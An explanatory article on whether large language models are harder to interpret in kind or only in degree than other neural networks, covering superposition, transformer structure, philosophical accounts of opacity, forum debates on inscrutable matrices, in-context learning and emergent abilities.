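# Are large language models harder to interpret in kind, or only in degree, than other neural networks?

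## What it means to interpret a neural network, and what a difference in kind would be

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers. Engineers design the outline of the arithmetic, and an automatic procedure called training finds the numbers. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large neural network trained to predict the next token of text (a word or piece of a word) and usually trained further to follow instructions. Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute and why they produce their outputs. It covers all kinds of networks, including those that label photographs, play board games or predict the shapes of proteins. Researchers disagree about whether language models are hard to interpret because of something specific to them, or only because of their size and the breadth of their training.

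### From weights to a next token

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 turns the inputs 3 and 1 into 4. The inputs 1 and 3 give a sum of −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron's output is called its activation. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input.

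Training starts from random weights. The loss measures how bad the network's output is on an example. For a language model it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raising that probability from 0.25 to 0.26 lowers the loss from 1.39 to 1.35. For each weight *w*, gradient descent computes how fast the loss *L* changes as *w* increases, then moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers *L*, replacing *w* with *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small number that sets the step size. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, a model repeats this process trillions of times and may have billions or even trillions of parameters (the weights and biases together). Researchers can read every parameter and record every activation on any prompt, but the article argues that this doesn't let them explain or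 predict what the model will do with a new prompt.

Most language models use a design called the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the standard architecture in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. The lecture notes *Transformers* give the sizes for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The model first replaces each token with a vector of 12,288 numbers. These vectors then pass through 96 layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called an MLP then processes each position separately. Attention is needed because words can depend on other words far away in the text. O'Connor (2025), in *Transformers (II)*, gives the examples of "The keys", a plural subject that requires "are" later in the sentence, and "bank", which can mean a riverside or a business depending on the surrounding words. After the last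 layer, the model multiplies the final vector once more to produce 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass.

Each attention layer and each MLP adds its output to the running vector without overwriting anything. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus the sum of these outputs, which an analyst can separate term by term. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this makes transformers particularly open to analysis, so the architecture is not an obvious source of special difficulty.

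### Three features in two neurons

Interpretation would be much easier if each neuron stood for one thing, but only some do. Elhage, Hume and colleagues report in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to something recognisable such as a curve, and that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of activation, usually a direction in the space of all possible activations, that stands for something a person can name, such as "text in French". Barez and colleagues add the condition that turning the feature up or down should change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

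The leading explanation for messy neurons is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with an example small enough to check by hand. Two neurons have to record how much red, green and blue a colour contains. Give red the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), which are three arrows of equal length set 120 degrees apart. A colour with amounts *r*, *g* and *b* then produces the activations

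*r*·(1, 0) + *g*·(−1/2, √3/2) + *b*·(−1/2, −√3/2).

The first neuron's activation is 1 for pure red and −1/2 for both pure green and pure blue. Nobody could name what it represents, although the two neurons together distinguish the three colours.

We recover a feature by multiplying the activations by the corresponding numbers in that feature's direction, adding the products, and applying ReLU. Pure red scores 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others, and ReLU sets the two negative scores to zero. Red and green together score 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue, so ReLU leaves the right two features at half strength. The method fails when all three colours are present. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both produce the activations (1/3, 0), so nobody could tell from the neurons which it was. If at most two colours ever occur together,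 different amounts always produce different activations.

This is why superposition suits sparse features, which are absent from most inputs, as most topics are absent from most sentences. For *d* neurons and *n* features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that if the feature directions are suitably spread out, a random set of up to the order of *d*/log *n* active features can be recovered with high probability. A guarantee that covers every possible set of active features holds only up to the order of √*d*.

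Training can produce such arrangements by itself. Elhage and colleagues gave small networks 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions in which to represent them. A network without ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with ReLU did the same when the features were common, but as the features became rarer it stored more than five, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The data were synthetic and contained no language, so superposition is not peculiar to language models. The results only weakly support the further idea that language models lack clean neurons simply because they have more features, and rarer ones. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.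 One of their reasons is a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Researchers usually separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features in a large dictionary. In the colour example, it would receive only pairs of numbers and would have to discover the three directions. Its loss adds the squared error of the reconstruction to a penalty on the total strength of the active features, which favours descriptions that use few features. Dictionaries are commonly four to eight times as wide as the activations they describe, so at the upper end a GPT-3 vector would have 98,304 candidate features. A person or another language model then has to name the features by looking at the text that activates them.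 Barez and colleagues caution that many of the resulting features may play no causal part in the network.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that accounts for one behaviour. The standard example is a pair of attention heads (units that work in parallel inside an attention layer) that continue repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Vera Lindqvist" and "Vera" appears again, the pair raises the probability of "Lindqvist". Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching its parts off, or by replacing their activations with those from a different input, and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected if the circuit is correct. This kind of work, which explains behaviour by the computation that the weights and activations carry out, is called mechanistic interpretability.

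### Predicting, explaining and rewriting

Interpreting a neural network can mean predicting its outputs without running it, explaining its mechanism, or rewriting it as a rule-based system, that is, a program, decision tree, automaton or set of if-then statements that a person can read and run without the network. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, criticized the literature for using one word for several distinct ideas and rarely defining any of them. The distinction matters here because a network can be interpretable in one of these three senses but not in another.

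Each kind of interpretation has its own standard of success. Explanations meant for prediction are judged by simulatability, which is how well a person given the explanation can predict the model's output on new inputs. (The *Mythos* article uses the word more strictly, for a model whose every calculation a person could step through in reasonable time.) Explanations of mechanism are judged by faithfulness, which is how closely they match what the network computes, rather than how plausible they sound. A set of rules has to reproduce the network's outputs and be short enough to read.

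Someone can understand how a program works without being able to predict what it will do. The online essay *An Analogy for Interpretability* describes a chess program that lists every possible game as a branching tree, marks each finished game as a win, loss or draw, and works backwards, giving every position the best result that the player to move can force. It then plays the move with the best result. A beginner can follow this description, which leaves out nothing about the mechanism or the rules, but it gives almost no help in predicting a move. There are 20 possible first moves, 400 sequences of two moves and 8,902 of three, and no physical computer could finish the tree. In the essay's terms, the program has low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output), but a short description does not make the cases it generates easy to grasp.

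Nobody can run that program, but something similar is true of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997 (University at Buffalo slides, *Chess and Informatics*). Its programmers knew the criterion by which it chose moves, but Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that they still could not foresee the moves themselves. A companion entry, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, explains that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by copying it. The programmers could predict the game's outcome, a win for Deep Blue, better than they could predict any single move.

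The argument applies only when unaided people try to predict exact outputs on tasks the machine does better than they do. A person can easily predict that a language model will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". So a failure to predict an output may reflect the difficulty of the task more than the opacity of the network.

People can also predict a system's behaviour without understanding its mechanism. Someone who knows arithmetic can predict a pocket calculator's output without knowing its wiring. With neural networks, such predictions are risky because they rely on past behaviour. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical behaviour can work in radically different ways inside, and one may use a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

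Rules can reproduce a system's behaviour without usefully explaining it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, whose makers had stored in advance a good answer to anything a judge might ask. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to a lookup in a hash table. A table like this for a language model would be a complete set of if-then rules that matched the model on every prompt listed, but it would contain no information about how the network arrived at its answers. It would also be far too long to read. The *Mythos* article makes the same point about ordinary methods, since an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A network's weights and arithmetic already form an exact program, and the chess essay asks whether someone who had memorised all the weights of GPT-2,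 a predecessor of GPT-3, would have interpreted it. Most people would say no. Whether a network can be turned into rules is therefore an interesting question only if the length of the rules is limited.

### Two tests for a difference in kind

In 1967, the philosopher Mortimer Adler asked whether humans differ in kind from other animals, using distinctions that Economos (1968) sets out in *Identity and "The Difference"*. Two things differ in degree when both have a property and one has more of it. They differ in kind when one has a property that does not admit of degrees, such as being a prime number, and the other lacks it. Some differences in kind are superficial because a threshold on an underlying scale explains them. For example, ice is rigid and water flows, but both facts follow from the amount of molecular motion. A difference in kind is radical when no such threshold explains it.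 Adler also allowed for merely apparent differences in kind, where the gap is wide and nobody has an intermediate case to hand. Comparing a frontier language model with a small classifier of handwritten digits can easily make a difference in degree look like a difference in kind.

Economos objected that, on Adler's definition, everything differs radically in kind from everything else simply by being the individual it is, so the definition needs to restrict which properties count. Comparisons between neural networks need the same restriction. Language models take tokens as input and image classifiers take pixels, but that difference in kind is of no interest by itself. The relevant property is resistance to interpretation, which must be judged separately for prediction, mechanism and rules.

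Evidence from two tests can bear on the question. The matching test compares a language model with another network of the same size and similar breadth of training. If the language model is still harder to interpret, size and breadth cannot be the whole explanation. The every-size test takes methods that succeed on other networks and applies them to language models of increasing size, starting with the smallest. If the methods fail even on tiny language models, something other than scale is an obstacle. If they work on small models but fail on larger ones, scale is the likely cause.

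Neither test is conclusive. Parameters are easy to count, but breadth of training has no agreed unit, so either side can always object that the networks were poorly matched. A method may also fail because it is immature. The results could be mixed, with methods working on small language models but failing at a smaller size than they do on image networks. That should be reported as a difference of degree, with difficulty rising faster as language models grow. An abrupt change at a certain size would also count as a difference of degree under both tests, provided other networks changed in the same way at the same size. Researchers disagree about whether growth brings new kinds of behaviour.

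A difference of degree can still determine what people can do in practice. The strict version of simulatability requires a person to work through the calculation by hand. For each token, the last multiplication in GPT-3's forward pass turns a vector of 12,288 numbers into 50,257 scores, which takes about 618 million products. At one product per second without a break, a person would need nearly twenty years for this step alone, not counting the 96 layers before it. Similarly, the exhaustive game program works the same way in principle for noughts and crosses, but an ordinary laptop can solve that game completely in a moment.

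## The case that language models are only larger or broader

The view that language models are harder to interpret only in degree can rest on two claims. One is that they are hard to interpret because they are large. The other is that they are hard because their training text covers nearly everything, so any system that had learned as much would be just as hard. A huge network trained only to add numbers should be about as hard to interpret as a language model if size is the cause, but much easier if subject matter is the cause.

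### Opacity before language models

The argument from size starts from the fact that a neuron in a language model does the same arithmetic as one in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Attention is a partial exception, because the numbers it uses to mix information from different positions depend on the input, whereas a neuron's weights don't. But some image and protein networks also use attention, so it can't be what sets language models apart. If language models use the same operations as other networks, adding more of those operations should produce more of the same difficulty, and the difficulty should already appear in much smaller systems.

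Language models are epistemically opaque, but so is almost any substantial computation of the last eighty years. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the ones that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if human nature makes it impossible for the person ever to know them all. Humphreys argued that no human can examine and justify every step of a computer simulation, and he dated the start of this problem to the mid-1940s, when scientists first ran Monte Carlo methods (calculations based on random sampling) on electronic computers.

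A definition that puts nearly everything in one category is of little use for comparisons. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that the definition of essential opacity still leaves room for degrees. The same person can find one process more opaque than another, and can make a process less opaque by learning about it. Essential opacity adds a threshold, set by the person's capacities, below which learning can't reduce the opacity any further. In the terms Adler used to compare humans and animals, a system that crosses this threshold differs from simpler ones only superficially in kind, as water differs from ice. An image classifier with a few million weights would also cross it, so the threshold doesn't separate language models from other networks.

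In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that a person can lack about a system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data. Someone can have any one of these without the others. For example, an engineer may understand a program completely and still miss that a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a telescope's memory during one run.

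Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, apply Creel's scheme to Appel and Haken's 1977 proof of the Four Colour Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving neighbours the same colour. Appel and Haken's computer spent over a month checking 1,834 basic cases, and nobody can verify the proof by hand. But they knew what rule the program followed and how the code implemented it. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that has learned the same task from examples and has never made a mistake. An observer could tell which map the network was working on, but not how it reached its answer.

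This comparison partly supports the argument from size, because the imagined network does nothing with language and is still opaque. Duede and Davey treat language models and other deep networks together, and Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, adds that his own claims about opacity hold unchanged for transformers. But Appel and Haken's program was functionally transparent even though it took far more steps than anyone could follow, so the amount of computation can't be what makes a system opaque in this sense. The program repeated a short rule many times, whereas a trained network has a separate number for each weight and usually no known shorter description. In the argument from size, "size" should therefore mean the length of the shortest adequate description of the system. The parameter count gives only an upper limit on that length, and nobody has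 measured how much shorter the description of a large language model could be.

Humphreys had mentioned speed as a source of opacity, and Creel points out that even a trivial calculation runs too fast to watch, but a programmer can read the log afterwards. She thinks a large climate simulation is structurally opaque because it happens to be large and was added to piecemeal over the years, and that a smaller program of the same sort would be easier to understand. A neural network is harder to understand because its parts are tiny, simple and numerous, so a reader learns little from a map of them. Creel writes that it would be difficult to predict the outcome of all but the smallest networks without tracing each step. If she is right, networks become opaque at sizes far smaller than that of a language model.

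Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, object to calling neural networks black boxes, arguing that people designed and built them and therefore know their mechanism. But people wrote only the algorithm that does the learning, not the one that results from it. Duede and Davey point out that students in a first course often program the learning algorithm themselves, while the trained model is transparent only in the "numerically trivial" sense that anyone can look up its weights.

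### What size can explain

Another argument in the philosophical literature attributes opacity more directly to size. Most neural networks share five properties that people have blamed for opacity. They are large, they compute with continuous quantities, they are nonlinear, they contain internal variables that nobody assigned a meaning to, and they learn from small batches of data in a random order. The test is to add one of these properties to a model that anyone can read and see whether the model becomes unreadable.

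A small decision tree can output 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. It is easy to read, even though it is nonlinear because the effect of colour depends on shape. Short chains of functions like those in a network can also be nonlinear and easy to read. Suppose *f* is 3*x* + 4 if *x* is above 30 and *x* otherwise, and *g* is 4*f* + 3 if *f* is above 15 and *x* otherwise. Then *g* is *x* for inputs up to 15, 4*x* + 3 for inputs above 15 and up to 30, and 12*x* + 19 for larger inputs. Each further step can double the number of cases, so twenty steps could produce about a million, and the chain would be hard to follow only because it is long.

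A few continuous quantities or internal variables don't make a system hard to interpret either. A rule about people above a certain height and age is easy to follow, and using mass as shorthand for density times volume makes physics easier. Size does make interpretation harder, even when the method stays the same. Consider a classifier of film reviews that scores each word and adds up the scores. For a short review, one can explain the verdict by saying that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. For a review with thousands of relevant words, nobody could keep the explanation in mind.

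Training on data in a random order causes a separate kind of opacity, about how the weights got their values. Even a network with two weights is opaque in this way if nobody recorded the order of the data. But this opacity can't affect how readable the finished network is. Networks start from random weights, so one could, by a tiny chance, start with exactly the weights another network reached through training. The two would be equally easy or hard to read because they would be identical.

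This leads to the hypothesis that no small model is opaque in how it gets from inputs to outputs. The evidence for it is weaker than the neat results suggest. The test shows that size is enough to make a model opaque, but language models may also have other problems that making them smaller wouldn't fix. Testing one property at a time also can't rule out that several properties together make a model opaque. The usual answer is that online random forests (collections of decision trees that the computer updates as data arrive) are large, contain unnamed variables and learn step by step, but still count as readable. But if size is enough to make a model opaque, a forest with millions of branches shouldn't count as readable.

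A language model also differs from the film-review classifier in that its individual weights have no meaning by themselves. However many words the classifier covers, anyone can look up the score for "superb" and know what the number means. Size explains why both models can be too long to take in, but it doesn't obviously explain why a language model's weights can't be understood one at a time. The toy networks that showed superposition had the same problem, though they were tiny. The number and rarity of the features in their data had much to do with it, which suggests looking at subject matter for an explanation.

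### The argument from subject matter

The blogger 1a3orn makes this case in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The title refers to a complaint, common there at the time, that modern AI consists of huge tables of unintelligible numbers and that people should build it from something more readable. 1a3orn doubts that anything more readable is available.

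1a3orn's essay starts from the claim that general intelligence probably requires a massive number of simple, uniform, connected units. Animals became smarter by gaining more neurons, and within a few years simple networks outperformed translation and image recognition software that had taken decades to develop. 1a3orn doesn't call this evidence proof. Commenters replied that evolution is a poor guide because it works through small changes and under constraints that engineers don't have. For example, animals have legs because a living body has to stay connected, so their anatomy doesn't show that legs are better than wheels.

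The next claim is that ordinary matrix multiplication is the easiest to read of the systems of this kind that people know how to build. Biological neurons fire at different times, and in an artificial brain made of physical components, reading out just one connection strength could be a huge job. Several commenters replied that brains have the advantage of regions with fixed jobs, which transformers lack. They proposed networks built from separate modules with narrow channels between them. Their objection applies to any network without such modules, not only to language models.

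The third claim is that the hard part of a language model comes from the text it is trained on, whatever the model consists of. 1a3orn thinks this claim would probably survive even if the other two were false. If any other machine-learning system were trained on all human text and matched GPT-4's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, 1a3orn thinks it would obviously be no simpler. Networks build representations suited to their domain. An image network detects lines, then curves, then eyes and faces. Text covers everything that exists, as well as what might exist and what couldn't, so a good predictor of text has to represent far more.

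The essay argues that matrices aren't the obstacle by citing cases in which researchers had understood or controlled parts of a network. They had found neurons for Pokémon and for Catholicism, edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and redirected a maze-solving network by changing a single activation. One of the maze researchers replied that the essay had oversold the result, because the method could redirect the network to only perhaps half of the locations in many mazes. These partial successes, all from 2023 or earlier, show that some parts of some networks are readable. They can't show that the unread parts are hard because of the text, and 1a3orn grants that nobody had worked out the vast majority of the weights in models like GPT-4.

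The most direct objection to the third claim is that much of the mess comes from the models' structure. One commenter agreed that inherently readable alternatives were hopeless, but wrote that the models are full of superposition, untidy representations and misleading appearances, none of which the subject matter requires. 1a3orn accepted that the essay had made interpretability sound too easy. Superposition partly supports each side, because the rare features come from the text but designers choose the number of neurons. Lecomte and colleagues showed that some of the mess can arise even when a network has more than enough neurons.

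Another commenter suggested what seems the most reasonable compromise, that the complexity of the subject matter sets a minimum difficulty, and design and training choices determine how far a given model exceeds it. The commenter's example was regularisation, which penalises large weights during training. Penalising the squares of the weights leaves most of them small but not zero, whereas penalising their absolute values sets many to exactly zero, which leaves fewer connections to examine. If there is such a minimum, 1a3orn is right that no text predictor of GPT-4's quality will be simple, and the critics are right that present models may be much harder to interpret than necessary. Nobody knows what the minimum is. One reader thought it extremely likely that some simpler model with GPT-4's perplexity exists among all possible models. That may well be true, but the essay's prediction is only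 that any such model would be very hard to read at first.

Another argument starts from the hope that interpretability will succeed. If researchers could fully explain a network, they could write its algorithm as high-level code, much like the programs of older, hand-written AI. Readable code with the same abilities would then exist, so the unreadable form wouldn't be a necessary result of the subject matter. The reply in the discussion was that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it directly. Any network made of ReLU neurons seems to be equivalent to some enormous decision tree, but searching for that tree from scratch might take billions of years. The critics answered that programmers did write fairly good rules for evaluating chess positions by hand before networks replaced them. They also argued that a true interpretation would be the same algorithm that training found,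 so finding it can't take more computing power than the training run used.

The last answer is weaker than it seems, because training finds the algorithm in the form of weights, and a readable form might take much more work to find. Still, the objection shows that breadth and unreadability are different things. One commenter described an imaginary ChatGPT that skilled programmers had written by hand in Python. It contains a chess engine, an algebra package, a routine that checks rhymes, and a giant list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. If someone changes that entry to Canada, penguins start to appear in the program's poems about Canada. This program would be as broad as a language model and extremely long, but a reader could understand any part of it separately. Nobody knows whether such a program is possible to build. If it is, breadth explains why a full account of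 a language model would be long, but not why even one small part is so hard to explain briefly.

Finally, 1a3orn argues that inscrutability depends on the observer. Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions looked unintelligible until Kepler found his laws in them. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that writers on AI use "opacity" both for a property of systems and for the situation of the people who deal with them. The Kepler example supports optimism only if language models resemble the solar system in having simple laws. A commenter doubted that they do, because intelligence probably has no such short description, as 1a3orn also suggests in the essay. Even if inscrutability depends on the observer, the same people study language models and image networks, so we can still ask which they find harder.

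### Labels and unlabelled models

Both arguments assume that there are readable models to compare neural networks with. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, questions this assumption in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a LessWrong post from 2022. He focuses on the kind of causal diagram that the computer scientist Judea Pearl popularized. In the standard example, which looks clear, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

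Wentworth argues that the model looks interpretable mostly because of its labels. The mathematics doesn't depend on the words "rain" and "sprinkler", and the same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's productivity. If random strings replaced the words, the model would compute exactly what it did before, but it would no longer look so interpretable. Wentworth thinks interpretability is about connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world, and a label doesn't establish that connection. A node labelled "tree" may not track trees, and checking whether it does is the same problem as checking a neuron. He even suggests that neural networks have the advantage of making our ignorance obvious.

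A later reviewer of the post thought the point important but the title too strong. If one method solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and another needs 5,000, it makes sense to call the five-parameter model more interpretable. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is readable in practice and the comparison hardly matters. The reviewer would have preferred a title to the effect that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too.

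The sprinkler model supports the reviewer's point. If each of its five variables has two possible values, the model needs eleven numbers: one for the season, two each for the sprinkler and the rain, four for the wet pavement and two for slipperiness. Without any labels, a person could still calculate every prediction by hand. They could also see from the arrows that, once the fourth variable is known, knowing the first three doesn't help predict the fifth. So the unlabelled model passes the tests for prediction and for mechanism. It lacks a connection to pavements and rain, but that connection is only part of what people want from an interpretation.

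Labels can also reflect measurements, as when a real study names a variable "rain" because somebody measured rainfall. Duede makes a similar observation about linear regression, where nearly every variable corresponds to something observed, and about neural networks, whose inputs and outputs stand for quantities such as a height in centimetres. This correspondence fails in the hidden layers. Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest for variables that a system generates itself, and a causal model of everything in human text would need a great many of these.

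That is also the main weakness of the reviewer's comparison. Someone replied, without giving measurements, that probabilistic models which grow with their data would usually need about as many parameters as deep learning does. They need far fewer only when people understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all the structure in them. Neither condition holds for text. If this is right, small models are readable because their problems are small, and replacing neural networks with causal diagrams wouldn't make a system like GPT-4 easier to read.

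### Whether breadth is a matter of degree

1a3orn's central question is whether a language model is harder to interpret than other possible models of the same text. A negative answer would show that the transformer doesn't cause the difficulty. It wouldn't show that language models differ from image networks only in degree, because the difficulty could come from the domain, and language could be a different kind of domain rather than just a broader one.

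Some facts favour treating breadth as a quantity. Engineers can train a language model on children's stories, on legal documents or on most of the internet, and these form a rough series from narrow to broad. Collections of photographs can also range from narrow to broad in their subjects. If models become harder to interpret at a similar rate along both series, language isn't needed to explain the difficulty. This is hard to test because there is no agreed unit of breadth. The number of features that a sparse autoencoder finds won't serve as one, because researchers choose the size of its dictionary beforehand.

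1a3orn thinks text is broader because it can describe what doesn't exist and what couldn't exist, but that reason supports a difference in kind. A photograph can show an empty kennel, but it contains no statement that there is no dog, or about what would have happened if it had rained. Negation and hypothesis are a different sort of thing from curves and faces. On Adler's definition this is a difference in kind, and adding more photographs won't remove it.

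A difference in what text can express does not by itself make a network harder to interpret, and neither does the difference between tokens and pixels. Evidence that it does would have to show that methods which find a network's representation of a dog fail on its representation of a missing dog, at the same size and with comparable training. That result would support a difference in kind. If the methods worked equally well on both, breadth could still be a matter of degree, and language models would be harder to interpret because they have more such representations.

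## The case that language models differ in kind

Most arguments for a difference in kind concern how language models behave rather than what text can express. A property separates language models in kind from other networks only if every language model has it, however small, no network without language has it, and it makes some sort of interpretation harder. If an image network also has the property, language isn't the cause, and if small language models lack it, the cause is probably size or training.

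### New tasks without new weights

Most earlier networks did one job, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and engineers trained each on examples that people had annotated. Models trained only to predict the next token turned out to handle a vast range of tasks. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) consider this the change that transformed the field. The user now sets the task in the prompt. A capable model continues "cold → hot, tall → short, early →" with "late", and "cold → froid, tall → grand, early →" with "tôt". Researchers call this ability to pick up a task from the prompt, with no change to the weights, in-context learning.

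Suppose *F* is the function that the weights compute, *c* is the list of worked examples and *x* is the last word. *F*(*c*, *x*) is one fixed function, but each choice of *c* gives a different function of *x*, so an interpreter can't say what the model does with "early" without specifying *c*. A circuit that produces antonyms may play no part in translating into French. Nobody can list all the choices of *c* in advance, so a set of rules for the whole model would have to cover tasks that nobody has thought of.

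The notation by itself proves little. If the top half of a photograph is fixed, an image classifier becomes a function of the bottom half, but nobody would say that it had learned a new task. However, networks without language can also learn new tasks from their input. In 2001 Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on many different quadratic functions. The network could then learn a new quadratic function from examples while its weights stayed frozen. In 2016 Wang and colleagues, and separately Duan and colleagues, obtained a similar result with reinforcement-learning agents, which train on rewards. When given slot machines with unfamiliar odds, the agents came to favour the better machine without any change to their weights. In 2022 Bar and colleagues trained a network to fill in missing parts of figures. When given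 an image, an altered version of it and a second image, the network filled in a similarly altered version of the second.

Small language models have only a crude form of in-context learning. For example, researchers have found that transformers with just two layers can contain pairs of attention heads that continue repeated names. Learning an unfamiliar task from a few examples takes a much larger model.

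So in-context learning by itself doesn't separate language models from other networks. The range of tasks does seem to separate them, though there is no agreed way to measure that range. The recurrent network of 2001 could learn only quadratic functions, whereas a large language model can handle translation, arithmetic and rhyme, as well as tasks that a user makes up on the spot.

### Outputs without an answer key

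An image classifier assigns each image a label from a fixed list, and each test photograph usually has a recorded correct label. A researcher can ask why the network chose "wolf" rather than "husky", and knows which label was wrong. A single forward pass of a language model also scores a fixed list of options, which for GPT-3 is 50,257 tokens. But each chosen token becomes part of the next input, so a 100-token reply is one of about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences, and very many of them may be acceptable. Benchmarks avoid this problem by using questions with a single correct answer, which excludes most of what people use the models for.

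Without an answer key, an interpreter can be unsure which behaviour needs explaining. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* discusses tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In one test, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model should predict that the person expects chocolate inside. Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did about as well on such tests as nine-year-olds. Ullman then made small changes to the stories, such as making the bag transparent, and found many cases where GPT-3.5 failed. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Pi and colleagues later removed many of these errors by spelling out what the changes implied, such as that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. The model may therefore have failed because it missed these implications, and not because it couldn't track beliefs. Anyone looking for a circuit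 that tracks beliefs would first have to decide which of the model's answers should come from that circuit.

This makes it harder to guess what algorithm a model uses, because it helps to know what the algorithm is for. It affects checking a guess less, because an explanation can be faithful whether or not the output is right. If switching off a proposed circuit lowers the probability of "chocolate" by the predicted amount, the explanation passes a test that doesn't depend on whether "chocolate" is correct.

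Image generators have no single correct output either, since a dog can be pictured in many ways, but their outputs can still be regular enough to study. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes experiments with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Models with quite different designs produced nearly identical images when they started from the same noise.

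Open-ended output alone doesn't make a model hard to interpret. An n-gram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from the few words before it, using a table of counts. It can generate text of any length, and there is no correct text for it to produce, but anyone can look up in the table why it gave a high probability to a particular word.

### Abilities that appear abruptly

In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, a definition that *Emergence* (2025) quotes in its survey of the idea across the sciences. On some tasks set through examples in the prompt, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain scale, then did far better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. If abilities appear without warning as models grow, a full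 explanation of a small model might help little in explaining a larger one, which could contain mechanisms that the small one lacks.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. The chance of a fully correct answer is then *p*¹⁰, which is 0.1% when *p* is 0.5, 11% at 0.8, 35% at 0.9, and 60% at 0.95. So *p* could rise steadily while the share of fully correct answers stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

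*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found this pattern in real models. Across nineteen models, scores on a set of multi-step questions stayed close to zero up to a certain amount of training compute, then rose sharply. Parameter count alone didn't determine the scores, since Qwen2.5-14B beat EXAONE 3.5-32B after training on three times as many tokens. The researchers fitted a regression to the weaker models' accuracy at each step of the questions. It correctly predicted the stronger models' accuracy at every intermediate step and failed only at the last. In one group of questions the last step was a simple division, which is unlikely to be an ability that only the biggest models have. The researchers think it more likely that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

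The choice of metric may not explain every case of emergence. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that abilities appeared once the loss in pre-training (the main stage of next-token prediction) fell to a certain threshold, even when measured with continuous metrics. They proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size. But loss doesn't determine abilities either. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites two models that predicted text equally well but had very different abilities on data unlike their training data. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports another proposal, that larger models are just predictably better at using the examples in a prompt and following instructions. If so, the emergent abilities would be a form of in-context learning.

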